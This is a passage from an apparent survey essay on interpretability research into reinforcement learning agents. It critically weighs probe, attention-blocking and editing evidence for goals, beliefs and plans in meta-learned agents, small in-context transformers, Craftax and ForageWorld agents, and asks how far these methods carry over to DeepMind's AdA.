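These tasks are too simple to support the conclusion. The network receives its last action and reward as inputs, so it could score 9.5 with the rule "repeat the last action if it was rewarded, otherwise switch", which needs no memory. In the corridor, it could keep going in the same direction and turn round only at a dead end. Even an agent that held a belief would be certain of the task after one informative result, so neither environment tests whether an agent can represent degrees of uncertainty. Mikulik and colleagues' comparison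 is much better evidence.

Alver and Precup also use their account to explain why Wang and colleagues' agent seemed to plan in the two-step task. To update its belief correctly, an agent has to consider how likely each transition is, so its choices can look as though it planned with a model. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) found no sign of model-based planning inside a meta-trained transformer.

An agent may not need a belief about everything it can't see. *Recurrent networks, hidden states and beliefs in partially observable environments* (Lambrechts, 2022) measured how much information recurrent networks' memories shared with the exact belief as the networks learned to estimate returns. The shared information increased for hidden variables that mattered for choosing actions and decreased for those that didn't. An agent's memory may therefore give some clue to what its training rewarded.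 But this can't distinguish between two goals that depend on the same variables. For example, the maze agent needs to know where it is whether its goal is the cheese or the corner.

### A social neuron and a "goal" neuron

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, DeepMind researchers Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) also examined the memory of an agent that learns in generated 3D worlds. Like Shah and colleagues' agent, it has to visit spheres in a hidden order, which repeats until the episode ends. The terrain, obstacles, sphere positions and correct order all vary. The agent gains 1 point for each correct sphere and loses 1 for each wrong one. With five spheres there are twelve possible cycles, and the agent can follow the correct one in either direction.

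During training, the agent sees an expert bot that knows the order. The bot appears and disappears, so the agent has to remember what it saw. The agent's memory is an LSTM with 512 units. An extra loss trains the network to predict where the expert is relative to the agent.

The researchers found what they call a *social neuron*, whose activation shows whether the expert is present. As an earlier version of the paper, *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), explains, they recorded the LSTM's output over 200 episodes and trained a classifier to detect the expert from it. The classifier learned a weight for each of the 512 neurons, and a few neurons received more than 90 per cent of the total weight.

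They then replaced the social neurons' recorded values with random ones, and in a separate test replaced all the other neurons' values. The classifier could still detect the expert from the social neurons alone. These tests, which the researchers call causal interventions, changed only the recorded data given to the classifier. The agent wasn't running, so the tests can't show whether it uses these neurons to decide what to do. The extra loss helps explain why the neurons exist, since an agent trained without it had none.

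The researchers found the *goal neuron* through a less systematic search. They looked at how much each neuron's activation varied over an episode and noticed one whose activation rose whenever the agent entered a sphere and stayed high until the agent left. The activation also rises when the agent re-enters a sphere for no reward, so receiving a reward isn't what triggers it. When the agent is alone, the activation rises less if the sphere brings a penalty or no reward, but a penalty makes no difference when the expert is present. The researchers suggest that the neuron is involved in anticipating reward and is related to "decisiveness and intention".

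The evidence does not fully support the neuron's name. The neuron responds when the agent is already inside a sphere, whereas a representation of the pursued goal should indicate which sphere the agent is heading for. The researchers report only a correlation and did not ablate the neuron. It could just detect that the agent is inside a sphere, adjusted somewhat for whether a reward is likely.

Bhoopchand and colleagues describe the two neurons as holding part of the information a Bayes-optimal agent would need. But neither neuron appears to encode the order of the spheres, which is the most important part of that information.

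One of their behavioural experiments would be a good place to look for it. The expert demonstrated the correct cycle in one of two directions, which earn the same reward. In 1,000 trials, every correct cycle the agent completed went in the direction it had been shown. A researcher could compare the agent's memory after the two demonstrations, which lead to different routes through the same world. If copying the memory from one run into the other reversed the agent's route, that would be strong evidence that the memory holds the agent's plan or goal.

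Even then, the memory might contain a path through the world or an order of colours. Bhoopchand and colleagues say they can't tell which, and suggest testing this by moving the spheres at the moment the expert disappears. Like Shah and colleagues' agent, this one copies wrong demonstrations. It keeps repeating them after the expert has gone, so its memory can determine its behaviour even when this loses points.

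### Why XLand doesn't allow the same comparison

Mikulik and colleagues could check their networks' memories because they knew the right answer, which is rarely available. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes that solving a partially observed problem exactly is PSPACE-hard when the number of steps is limited, and in practice the computation quickly becomes unmanageable as problems grow. With no limit on the number of steps, no algorithm can solve every case. In XLand 2.0, an exact belief would have to cover the hidden production rules and the position of every object in a 3D world that the agent sees only through a small first-person image.

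Researchers may still be able to compute part of that belief. If they know how the tasks are generated, they could work out which hidden rules remain possible after the agent has tried certain pairs of objects, without working out the best policy. Those remaining rules would give a probe a definite target. The simulation test doesn't need an exact solution either, and Mikulik and colleagues suggest using it to compare trained agents. Two versions of AdA that simulated each other well would probably work in similar ways, but the test wouldn't reveal how they work.

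Bhoopchand and colleagues had no exact solution, but their tasks were all of the same kind. Entering a sphere always mattered, so they could look for a neuron that responded to it. In XLand 2.0, no single event matters in every task, because one task may require the agent to hold a cube and another to keep two objects apart.

Some newer work avoids the problem by building the belief into the agent. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) splits a recurrent network's state into an estimate and a measure of its uncertainty. *Particle Belief Representations for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) gives the policy a weighted set of guesses about the hidden state. These designs could make future agents easier to study, but they don't help with agents already trained without them.

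For existing agents, *When Does Reward Teach State?* (2026) describes a more useful procedure. It uses a linear probe for a hidden state, makes edits along the probe's direction, and compares them with random edits of the same size. It also tests the probe on random play, because a probe can look better than it is when the agent keeps its environment in only a few states. The procedure needs a known hidden state but not an optimal policy, so it could be used with the partial belief about production rules.

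Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies*, used a method that needs neither an exact solution nor a label for the hidden state. They let recurrent meta-RL agents attempt the same maze or video game level repeatedly without resetting their memories. Once an agent had adapted, its memory passed through nearly the same loop of states on every attempt. AdA also repeats its tasks, so a researcher could look for similar loops in its activations, although Li and colleagues didn't test transformers.

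A loop wouldn't identify a goal, because an agent that repeats the same route receives nearly the same observations each time. Li and colleagues attribute the loops partly to this repetition. They also found that the agents' states returned to the loop after a small disturbance, which is more useful to anyone who wants to edit a memory. Even if a researcher edits the right part of the memory, the agent's dynamics and its next few observations might undo the edit.

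## Small transformers that learn to navigate from context

AdA's memory is spread across many tokens rather than held in a single hidden state, so a researcher would need to find out what the tokens contain and which ones the network uses when it acts. Ching Fang and Kanaka Rajan did this for two much smaller transformers in *From Memories to Maps*. With their weights fixed, these networks use a record of earlier exploration to find rewards in unfamiliar mazes.

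### Acting on a record of exploration

Each token in the record describes one step as $(s, a, s', r)$: the state the agent was in, the action it took, the state it reached and the reward. A query token containing only the agent's current state follows the record, and the network outputs an action. Like AdA's tokens, these represent moments rather than places.

One network learned to navigate an open 5×5 grid with a reward on one square. The other learned to navigate binary trees with seven levels and up to 127 states, where the reward is at the end of a branch. In the trees, the agent can stay, go up to the parent, or go down to the left or right child. Both networks receive each state as ten numbers. A program generates new numbers for every maze, so the networks can't recognise a place from an earlier one. Nearby states get similar numbers, but the numbers don't give coordinates.

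Fang and Rajan trained the networks with supervised learning. For each query, training adjusted the weights to make the known best action more likely. The networks never learned from reward, although rewards appear in their input. They also didn't choose where to explore, since a random walk with a few added rules produced the record. AdA has to explore for itself and isn't given the best action.

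Both networks have only three layers, and training took about an hour on two GPUs. The researchers trained ten versions for each kind of maze and analysed the best one.

They also stopped the tokens in the record, which they call memory tokens, from attending to the query, so the network computes their contents without information about which state it will have to act from. This separates what the network computes in advance from what it computes at decision time. AdA's design has no such separation, because the token in which it makes one decision becomes part of its memory for the next.

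In the grid, the network usually earned close to the highest possible return after seeing the reward only once. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the return from each action in each state, did considerably worse, even after training to convergence on the same record. When the record contained only a roundabout route to the reward, the network took the shortest route in over 60 per cent of tests, compared with about 2 per cent by chance.

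### A direction on the grid

Fang and Rajan propose that the grid network works out where the states lie relative to one another, calculates the angle from the current state to the reward, and moves in roughly that direction. For example, if the agent is at (1, 2) and the reward is at (4, 1), the angle is

$$\theta = \operatorname{atan2}(1-2,\; 4-1) \approx -18^\circ$$

The closest action is "right". The network doesn't need a route, because the grid has no walls.

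Linear probes provide the first evidence for this. By the second layer, one probe could decode the agent's position from the query token with a total error of less than one square, and another could accurately decode the angle to the reward. The researchers tested both probes on mazes not used to train them. Probes could also decode both properties from the memory tokens, each of which initially described a single step.

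The transformer seems to form a map of positions that doesn't depend on the goal. As the record gets longer, the arrangement of the activations for the 25 states becomes more like the grid, even when the researchers set every reward in the record to zero. States in the same position in different mazes also come to have similar activations, although their ten-number codes are unrelated, which is why a probe trained on some mazes works on others.

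To find out which memories the network needs, the researchers blocked the query token's attention to all memory tokens that involved a chosen state, one layer at a time. This made little difference in the first and third layers. In the second layer, blocking states near the agent or the reward made the correct action less likely. This fits the idea that the second layer compares the agent's position with the reward's.

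The evidence is weaker than for the maze network, where Mini and colleagues steered the agent to a false cheese location. Blocking attention shows where the network gets its information, but not that it uses the angle to choose an action. The researchers could have tested this by changing the angle in the activations and checking whether the agent moved in the new direction, but they report no such edit.

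### A tree maze worked by hand

In the full tree, going up to the parent is the best action in all but six of the 127 states. Those six are on the route from the root to the reward, where the agent has to go down. A network that always moved to the parent would be right in about 95 per cent of states, but it would get stuck at the root.

Fang and Rajan propose that the network marks the memory tokens that lie on this route. At decision time, it checks whether a marked token involves the current state. If one does, the network reads the correct direction from that token. Otherwise, it goes up.

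A three-level tree illustrates how this could work. The root A has a left child B and a right child C, and the reward is at F, the left child of C. Suppose the agent's record is as follows.

| Step | Move | Reward | On the route A–C–F? | Action that reverses the move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A to B (left) | 0 | No | Parent |
| 2 | B to A (parent) | 0 | No | Left |
| 3 | A to C (right) | 0 | Yes | Parent |
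| 4 | C to F (left) | 1 | Yes | Parent |
| 5 | F to C (parent) | 0 | Yes | Left |
| 6 | C to A (parent) | 0 | Yes | Right |

If the agent is now at A, it should go right. Step 3 records that move, but the network can't mark that step's token, because a token can attend only to earlier tokens and the agent had not yet found the reward at step 3.

The token for step 6 can be marked because it comes later. The token for step 5 can detect the reward at F by attending to step 4, and the token for step 6 can then get from step 5 the information that C is on the route. By attending to step 3, it can also get the information that C is the right child of A, so reversing the move means going right. The query token only has to attend to a marked step that ended at A and select the reverse action. If the agent were at B, there would be no marked step that ended there, and the agent would go up.

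The experiments broadly support this account. Probes could decode both the mark and the reverse action from the memory tokens that enter the last layer. The output didn't change when the researchers let the query token in that layer attend only to memory tokens involving the current state, or only to tokens for moves along the route, in either direction. The network did worse when they allowed only tokens that involved the current state but were off the route.

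The result for moves away from the reward is the most informative. Those tokens record the action "parent", which is the wrong answer on the route, yet attending to them is enough for the network to go down the correct branch. This suggests that the network has added information to those tokens, but doesn't prove it, because the query token could still attend to everything in the first two layers and may have picked up part of the answer there.

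How the marks spread is less clear. The probe for the mark first becomes accurate for tokens nearest to the reward and farthest from it, and then for those in between. Memory tokens pass through only two layers before the last layer reads them. A mark moving one step along the route per layer couldn't cover six steps, so the network must combine longer stretches at once or use some shortcut. Similar codes for nearby states could provide that shortcut, although the broad pattern of results was much the same in a version without them.

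### Neither values nor a search for a route

Fang and Rajan conclude that their networks use neither a model-free nor a model-based method. A model-free method typically learns the values of states or actions and chooses those with higher values. A model-based method predicts what its actions would lead to and uses the predictions to choose between them.

They tested for values by training probes to predict

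$$V^*(s) = \gamma^{d(s,g)}$$

where $d(s,g)$ is the number of moves from state $s$ to the reward at $g$. In the grid, with $\gamma = 0.8$, the average error was only about 0.04. But the probes did even better when the researchers replaced the number of moves with the straight-line distance. A square two to the right and two up is four moves away, but only 2.8 squares away in a straight line. Since the agent can't move diagonally, the probe was probably reading the map.

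In the tree, a probe for values with $\gamma = 0.8$ explained at most 53 per cent of the variation. A probe for values with $\gamma = 0.4$ was accurate, but those values are no use for finding a distant reward because they fall to 0.16 two moves from the reward and to about 0.004 six moves away. Some journeys across the tree take twelve moves.

To test for planning, the researchers estimated how much each memory token contributed to the chosen action. Tokens near the agent and near the reward contributed most, and those in between contributed little or nothing. When the researchers blocked the query token's attention to the states in between, the network still chose correctly, although it would need those states if it traced a route when it had to act.

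This is good evidence that the networks don't trace a route at decision time, but weaker evidence that they don't plan at all. In the tree, the memory tokens already mark the route to the reward before the query arrives, and the network seems to have found that route by joining steps together. This is close to a stored plan. It may not count as one if a plan has to be compared with alternatives, but the network had none to compare because a tree has only one direct route between any two states.

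Neither maze requires much planning. In the open grid, the agent can head straight for the reward, and in the tree it can follow the rule "go up unless you are on the route". Fang and Rajan accept that meta-learning might produce more familiar kinds of planning in other settings. XLand 2.0 could be such a setting because it has production rules and dead ends.

The grid network's shortcuts look like route planning, but it may only be following an angle.

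### Temporal-difference learning in a transformer's layers

Other researchers started from a known learning algorithm and asked whether attention could implement it. Much of this work concerns temporal-difference (TD) learning, which estimates the value of each state under a fixed policy. TD moves its estimate for a state a fraction of the way toward the reward that followed plus the discounted estimate for the next state.

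Wang, Blaser and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Can Learn Temporal Difference Methods for In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, constructed a transformer in which each layer performs one round of these corrections. Their network uses linear attention, which leaves out the step that turns the scores into coefficients adding up to one. Its input is a record of $n$ steps, and layer $l$ computes

$$w_{l+1} = w_l + \frac{\alpha}{n} \sum_{j=0}^{n-1} \left(R_{j+1} + \gamma w_l^{\top}\phi_{j+1} - w_l^{\top}\phi_j\right)\phi_j$$

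Here $\phi_j$ is the code for the state at step $j$, $R_{j+1}$ is the reward that followed, $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction, and $w_l^{\top}\phi$ is the estimated value of the state with code $\phi$. The part in brackets is the TD error.

Suppose an agent walks from A to B for no reward, then from B to C for a reward of 1, and the episode ends. Each state has a separate code, all estimates start at zero, $\gamma$ is 0.9, and each update moves an estimate all the way to its target. The first layer raises the value of B to 1 but leaves A at 0, because it computes A's update from B's old value of 0. The second layer uses B's new value to raise A to 0.9, so the effect of the reward moves back one step per layer.

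The numbers in $w_l$ change with every record, so they are not weights of the transformer, and the network doesn't store them in one place. By construction, each memory token carries the current TD error for its own step, and the query token carries the estimated value of the current state. As in the tree maze, the memory tokens hold results the network has computed as well as what happened.

Each layer performs only one round, so accuracy depends on depth. *Towards Provable Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Chandra and Zhang, 2025) proves that with $L$ layers the expected error is at most $\gamma^L$ times the largest value, provided the input lists every state and its average successor. With $\gamma = 0.9$, this bound is about 4 per cent of the largest value for 30 layers but 53 per cent for six, the number AdA has. If AdA learns values this way, it probably has to spread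 the computation over many timesteps using its cached memory.

The tree-maze network has three layers, and Fang and Rajan could decode its values reliably only within two or three steps of the reward. In-context TD in three layers would spread value about that far from the reward. The match may be a coincidence, and repeating the value probes on their six-layer version would be an easy way to test this.

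### What training produces

A proof that suitable weights exist does not show whether training will find them. Wang, Blaser and colleagues make this clear by also constructing weights for three other learning algorithms, including residual gradient.

They therefore trained a three-layer transformer to predict values in 4,000 randomly generated tasks, leaving every weight in the attention layers free to change. Averaged over 30 runs, the learned weights closely matched the TD construction, not the one for residual gradient. This is much stronger evidence than a probe could give, because the researchers could compare the whole network with an exact algorithm.

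Wang, Blaser and colleagues did not see in-context TD emerge when every task had the same state codes or the same transition probabilities. A network can presumably store more of the answer in its weights when less changes between tasks. Tasks in XLand 2.0 vary a great deal, so AdA can do better by learning from its memory, but we can't infer from this variety which algorithm it uses.

That experiment trained the network with a form of TD, so the network might have copied the rule that trained it. Wang, Chandra and Zhang tested this by training a 30-layer network with Monte Carlo learning, which waits for the full return instead of using the estimate for the next state. This network learned the same in-context TD weights. They also prove that, as depth grows, these weights are among the best possible for both training objectives, but not that training always reaches them.

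Linear attention is another limitation, since practical transformers, including the one Fang and Rajan analysed, use ordinary attention. *Beyond Linear Attention* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends the construction to ordinary attention. In this version, a step in the record influences the estimate for a state more if it began in a similar state. The guarantee that the estimates converge requires almost all of each state's attention to go to steps that began in that same state, with a share above 95 per cent when $\gamma = 0.9$.

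### From predicting values to choosing actions

All these TD networks predict how much reward a fixed policy will earn. They don't choose actions, so they have no goal or plan for a researcher to find.

*Transformers Provably Implement In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Policy Improvement* (Liang and Lai, 2026) shows that one layer of linear attention can perform the updates of SARSA and actor-critic, two methods that improve a policy. *From Policy Evaluation to Off-Policy Control* (Mo, Zhao and Kong, 2026) shows the same for Q-learning with two layers. The first layer compares the actions available in the next state, and the second uses the result to update the values. This is a clear example of a network evaluating possible actions, though only one step ahead.

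In both studies, however, the researchers trained the transformer to reproduce the updates of the algorithm they hoped to find, so it is less surprising that they found it. Mo and colleagues also fixed which tokens could attend to which, so that each step in the record could attend only to the actions available in the state it led to. Even then, the network had difficulty learning to compare those actions precisely. The comparison uses a temperature $\tau$, and lowering it brings the network closer to picking the single best action. The worst-case number of training steps grows as $\tau^{-5}$, so halving the temperature makes training up to 32 times as long.

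These transformers also control an agent only indirectly. They output updated parameters for a separate value function or policy, which a program outside the network uses to choose actions. AdA outputs the action itself, so any update to its value estimates would have to stay inside its activations.

Imitation also limits what decision transformers can show about goals. They learn to predict sequences of recorded play, so a goal found inside one could belong to the recorded players, as with Algorithm Distillation. Fang and Rajan's networks have a similar problem because their labels came from a policy that always went to the reward. The networks had no opportunity to learn a different goal that earned as much reward, such as the maze agent's goal of reaching the corner.

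According to *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026), there is much less theory about in-context learning that emerges from reinforcement training than from imitation. Experiments that match AdA's training are also missing here. Wang, Blaser and colleagues used reinforcement to train a network that only predicts values, and Fang and Rajan used correct answers to train a network that chooses actions. AdA learned to choose actions from reward, which neither of these networks did.

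A researcher could begin to close that gap by retraining the tree-maze network with reward instead of correct answers, then repeating the probes and attention tests. If the memory tokens still marked the route, there would be more reason to look for similar marks in AdA. The agent would also have to explore for itself, so its memory might need to track which branches it hadn't tried, which the original network didn't need to do.

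## Agents in the survival worlds Craftax and ForageWorld

In *Searching for Goals*, Thomas Bush, who also led the study that found plans in a Sokoban agent, and his colleagues looked for goals in a transformer that learned from reward, rather than from correct answers as Fang and Rajan's transformers did. Their agent plays Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, in which it has to survive, fight monsters, gather materials and craft tools. It earns a reward the first time it completes each achievement in a series of increasing complexity.

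The agent is a Gated Transformer-XL, a variant of the network AdA uses, and attends to a buffer of past observations. It has about five million parameters, roughly a seventieth as many as single-player AdA, and learned from a billion steps of play. It receives a symbolic description of its surroundings instead of an image, so it doesn't have to learn to recognise objects. It also has no new recipes to discover, whereas the hidden rules in XLand 2.0 can differ between tasks.

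### Four candidate goals

The project was based on Wentworth's 2022 proposal of "retargeting the search". If an agent has a general reasoning process that takes a goal as an input, researchers could redirect the agent by replacing that input. Craftax seemed a good place to look for such a process because an agent there could benefit from a single planner that it can aim at different goals. The game's tasks build on one another (a pickaxe requires a crafting table, which requires wood) and use the same survival, combat and navigation skills.

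To look for the agent's current goal in its activations, the team trained linear probes on them to predict the next achievement the agent would complete, the next type of item it would gather, the next item it would craft, and the next square in view it would interact with. For comparison, they trained the same kind of probe on the raw observation.

The probes on the activations were accurate, but no more accurate than the probes on the observation. The team thinks this is because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the best next step clear. An agent that has no wood and is standing beside a tree will probably gather wood next, and a probe can predict this without access to the agent's goal.

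The team also added the probes' vectors to the agent's activations to try to change its goal, but this did not make the agent pursue other goals.

They concluded that the activations contain no information about goals beyond what the observation contains, and that the agent therefore doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. The second claim doesn't follow from the first, because a network can compute something from its input and rely on the result even if a probe could compute the same thing from that input. In the maze agent, for example, a probe on the input image could presumably find the cheese, yet changing one activation in channel 55 often sent the mouse elsewhere. The failed edits are better evidence that the agent lacks these goals, but edits can fail for other reasons.

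### Why the edits may have failed

The researchers may have looked for the wrong concepts. All four candidate concepts describe the next event of some kind, in categories taken from the game. The agent might instead track which of its needs is most urgent, or which direction looks most promising. *Looking for goal representations in an RL agent update post* points out that redirecting an agent requires knowing which of its internal encodings corresponds to the desired goal. A probe's accuracy doesn't show that it has found that encoding. If a probe for "gather wood next" mostly detects a nearby tree and an empty inventory, adding its vector may only give the agent a confused impression of a tree.

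The team may also have edited the wrong place. The write-up doesn't specify which layers they edited or how large the edits were. The right place to edit can differ from layer to layer, as it did in Leela. In a transformer with a memory, earlier tokens could also hold the goal and restore it after an edit to the current token.

Finally, there may be no single stored goal. The agent could have learned many separate responses, such as mining coal when it sees coal and has a pickaxe, and its surroundings would determine which one it uses. This explanation is closest to the team's view, and it accounts for both the probe results and the failed edits. But the other two explanations also fit the failed edits, and the probe results do little to exclude them.

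A more informative test would use only situations where the observation doesn't determine the choice, like the decision square in the maze. For example, the agent might be between a tree and some stone and have a use for both. If a probe on the activations could predict its choice several steps before it moved, and a probe on recent observations could not, the agent would have to have something like an intention. The activation probe's vector would also be a better candidate for editing, because the probe couldn't have predicted the choice from the surroundings alone.

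### Redirecting the agent through its weights

The team had more success when they changed the agent's weights. They trained the agent for another 50 million steps with a different reward, such as one given only for killing cows, and heavily penalised changes to the weights to keep them small. They then copied only the weights that had changed most into the original agent and measured how much of the new reward it earned over 1,000 episodes.

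The team did this for twelve rewards: hunting four kinds of creature, gathering four materials, making torches or arrows, and placing stone on water or lava. Copying between 500 and 50,000 of the five million weights (0.01 to 1 per cent) was enough for the original agent to do as well as the retrained one. When they copied the weights for two rewards at once, the agent mostly pursued both.

The same weights also tended to change when the team repeated the extra training with five different random seeds for the environment. The team takes this as evidence that some of these weights correspond to particular goals. However, all five runs started from the same trained agent, so the same weights may have changed only because they were the easiest to adjust. The penalty on changes also favours solutions that alter few weights. The experiment therefore identifies weights that can redirect the agent,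 but these may not have stored a goal beforehand.

The team doubts that this is long-term planning. They suggest that training for coal may only strengthen existing habits that are useful for gathering it. Making a torch takes several steps, because the agent has to bring wood and coal to a crafting table. But normal Craftax training already rewards the agent for learning many such steps, so a chain of habits could produce the whole sequence.

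The method also needs new training for every goal, and the team found no common set of weights that they could use to redirect the agent to any goal. In their summary they say the agent has no redirectable long-term reasoning at all, but in their discussion they call the weight results inconclusive, which is the safer conclusion. *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*, another posting of the same study, describes it as preliminary research.

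### Studying an agent as if it were an animal

*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Berg, Rajan and colleagues, 2025) starts from the agent's behaviour, whereas the Craftax team started from a list of possible goals. It introduces ForageWorld, a modified version of Craftax with a 96×96 grid, of which the agent sees only a 9×11 window around itself. The agent eats cows, which appear at fixed points, wander, and run out as it eats them, so it has to leave each patch and return later. It also has to drink, sleep and avoid predators. Every episode takes place in a new arena and usually ends with the agent's death.

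At each step the agent earns

$$R = 0.1\left(1 + \sum_{k} \operatorname{sign}(x_k - 5)\right)$$

where $x_k$ stands for health, food, drink and energy in turn. With all four above 5, the reward is 0.5. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that the agent earns positive reward only in that case, but by their formula it still earns 0.3 with one of them below 5 and 0.1 with two. It can therefore afford to neglect a need for a while. The reward never mentions patches, routes or exploration, and the agent receives no goal description.

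The main agent is a GRU with 512 hidden units and about 6.5 million parameters in total. It has an extra output that estimates its position relative to where it started and is trained using the true position.

The researchers traced the agent's paths and found two phases. In a new arena, it first made widening loops from the starting point and back, in different directions, much as ants and bees do in unfamiliar places. Later it moved mostly between food patches it had already found, by fairly direct routes. An agent without memory got stuck in small loops and died much sooner.

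To see why the agent returned to one patch and not another, the researchers fitted a logistic regression to 7,978 observations from five agents. It predicts the probability of a return from seven facts about the agent's history with a patch:

$$\Pr(\text{return}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 x_1 + \dots + \beta_7 x_7)}}$$

The formula leaves out a small adjustment for each agent. The agent preferred patches it had visited recently (a coefficient of about 0.6 in absolute value) and patches where it had seen more cows (about 0.5). The other five coefficients were all below 0.1, although the agent did slightly avoid patches where it had met predators.

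These factors explain only a little of the agent's behaviour. The regression's log-likelihood of −5,019 corresponds to an average probability of about 0.53 for the actual outcomes ($e^{-5019/7978}$, a geometric mean), compared with 0.5 for a coin toss. The seven factors also leave out distance. The patch an agent visited most recently will often be the nearest, so an apparent preference for recent patches could partly be a preference for close ones.

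The regression relates the agent's choices to its past, which is evidence of memory, and the researchers date each choice to only 50 steps before the agent eats. This doesn't show that the agent plans its returns up to hundreds of timesteps ahead, a claim Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) make in an online article with the same title as the paper. They also concede in the article that behaviour alone can hardly distinguish planning from a simple heuristic or from deciding where to go moment by moment.

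### Where the agent will be in 100 steps

The researchers therefore turned to the hidden state, $h_t$. For each interval $\Delta t$, they trained a linear decoder to predict where the agent would be that many steps later, or had been that many steps earlier:

$$(\Delta x, \Delta y) = A h_t + b$$

Here $A$ is a 2 × 512 matrix, and a penalty keeps its entries small. Each decoder was trained on the first three quarters of every episode and tested on the last quarter. Up to 50 to 100 steps into the past and the future, the decoders beat a baseline based on the agent's average displacement.

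The 2026 article calls this a strong indicator of planning. But Bush and colleagues count something as planning only if the agent evaluates the consequences of its actions. A decoder that predicts a future position doesn't show that the agent evaluated anything, or even that the agent predicted that position.

A decoder may be able to beat this baseline using only the agent's current position. Suppose the agent is 40 squares east of the centre, near the arena's eastern edge. Because it has little room to go further east and often returns to the centre, it will probably move west over the next 100 steps. The decoder would also do well while the agent was asleep, which was about a quarter of the time, if the hidden state showed that it was sleeping. A fairer baseline would receive the agent's true position, recent movement and current needs.

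Another result supports this explanation. When the researchers trained agents without the extra position output, decoding accuracy fell to chance for both past and future positions. That output concerns only the present position, so decoding future positions seems to depend on the agent having learned to report where it is now. AdA's predictions of its next few steps raise a similar problem.

Agents without the position output did worse in large arenas but not in small ones, and the researchers report little change in the agents' movement patterns. So agents can forage in much the same way with or without the linearly decodable representation of position that was supposed to reveal their plans. They may store their position in a form a linear decoder can't read, or rely on cruder cues.

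### The edit that ForageWorld still needs

The researchers trained versions of the agent without memory, without the position output, with a narrower view, and with no ability to harm predators. Comparing these versions shows which parts and conditions help an agent learn, but each version is a different trained agent. The researchers report no edits to an agent's hidden state during foraging.

The decoders would make one such edit fairly easy to design. A researcher could shift the hidden state along the directions that encode position, so that it encoded a position ten squares east of the agent's true one, and keep applying the shift as the agent headed for a remembered patch. If the agent navigates by comparing its position with a stored location, it should arrive about ten squares west of the patch. It couldn't see the patch from there and correct its course, because its view extends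 at most five squares in any direction. If it reached the patch anyway, it would have to be using something other than the edited position.

Even a successful edit would change the agent's estimate of its position without showing what its goal is there, as with the cheese channels. To change the goal, a researcher would need to know how the agent represents its choice of destination, and there are many possibilities in ForageWorld. The agent could be heading for a particular patch, for cows in general, for water, or away from a predator. It could also have no destination and follow a rule such as "when hungry, go back towards the last place with cows". These possibilities would often produce the same path.

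Mini and colleagues had far fewer possibilities to consider, because cheese was the only object in the maze. Craftax and ForageWorld have many objects and many reasons to approach or avoid them, so a negative result from one list of probes is little evidence about concepts that weren't on the list. Purposeful behaviour also doesn't guarantee that the agent stores an editable goal, since it could move from one useful object to the next by following a collection of habits.

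## Which parts of the methods carry over to AdA

AdA is the largest of the agents discussed so far, and the published evidence about its goals and plans is the weakest.

| Agent | Network and size | One token or memory cell stands for | Goal | Adapts from memory | Strongest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze agent | Convolutional, 3.5 million parameters | A place in the maze | Fixed | No | Intervention: edits move the target |
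| Leela chess network | Transformer, 109 million | A board square | Fixed | No | Intervention, for look-ahead only |
| First XLand agent | LSTM with goal attention | Nothing known in advance | Supplied | Not trained to | Decoding |
| AdA | Transformer-XL, 353 million | A timestep | Supplied | Yes | Behaviour |
| Recurrent meta-learned agents | Mostly LSTMs, some with 512-number memories | Nothing known in advance | Fixed | Yes | Decoding, with partly successful writes to memory |
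| Small in-context transformers | Three layers | One step of exploration | Fixed | Yes, from a ready-made record | Intervention on attention |
| Craftax agent | Gated Transformer-XL, 5 million | A timestep | Fixed | No | Weight edits redirect it, activation edits fail |
| ForageWorld agent | GRU, 6.5 million | Nothing known in advance | Fixed | Learns each new arena | Decoding |

Researchers changed the choices of the maze agent and the chess network by editing activations, and in both, each activation corresponds to a known place. No work in the table has done the same with an agent that adapts. The layout may not fully explain this difference, since those two networks also have one fixed goal and see the whole maze or board. But the methods used on them depend on five assumptions, most of which AdA violates.

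### Known places and short lists

The first assumption is that the researcher knows where to look, as Mini and colleagues did in the maze. AdA's tokens correspond to moments rather than places, so a researcher would have to compare two runs at the same moment, such as when a hidden rule took effect or the agent reached a fork.

Not all large networks are built like AdA. In the robot policy studied in *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features* (2026), each token is a patch of the camera image, a word of the instruction or a part of the coming action, so a researcher would have some idea where to look for the target object. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* describes a variant of AdA that lengthens its memory by first passing the observations through a recurrent network, then letting the transformer attend to only some of the results.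 Each stored vector in that variant summarises a stretch of time, so even the moment it represents is less exact than in standard AdA.

The second assumption is that the researcher can list the concepts worth looking for. AdA's supplied goals would be easy to list, but the outcomes it pursues on the way to them would be harder. It might be trying to bring a sphere to a cube, test any pair of objects it hasn't tried, or avoid an object that ruined the last trial. The Craftax team faced the same difficulty with its four candidates.

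### Features without a list

A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that finds directions in another network's activations without being told what to look for. It turns the activations $h$ into a much longer list of numbers $z$, nearly all of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $h$ from that list:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat h = W_d z + b_d, \qquad L = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j z_j$$

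ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each number in $z$ measures how active one *feature* is, and the matching column of $W_d$ is that feature's direction. Raising $\lambda$ leaves fewer features active at once. Making $z$ longer than the list of activations is useful because a network can represent more quantities than it has activations, so each activation mixes several of them. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) treats these autoencoders as linear probes without known labels, and warns that they may not find every feature.

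*Interpretable GOHR Agents via Sparse Autoencoders* (Tan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests the method on an agent that, like AdA, has to discover a hidden rule. The agent sorts nine objects into four buckets, and the game accepts or rejects each move. Each episode uses one of two rules. For example, one rule sends circles to bucket 0 and the other sends them to bucket 1. The rules disagree about every shape, so a single move reveals which one applies.

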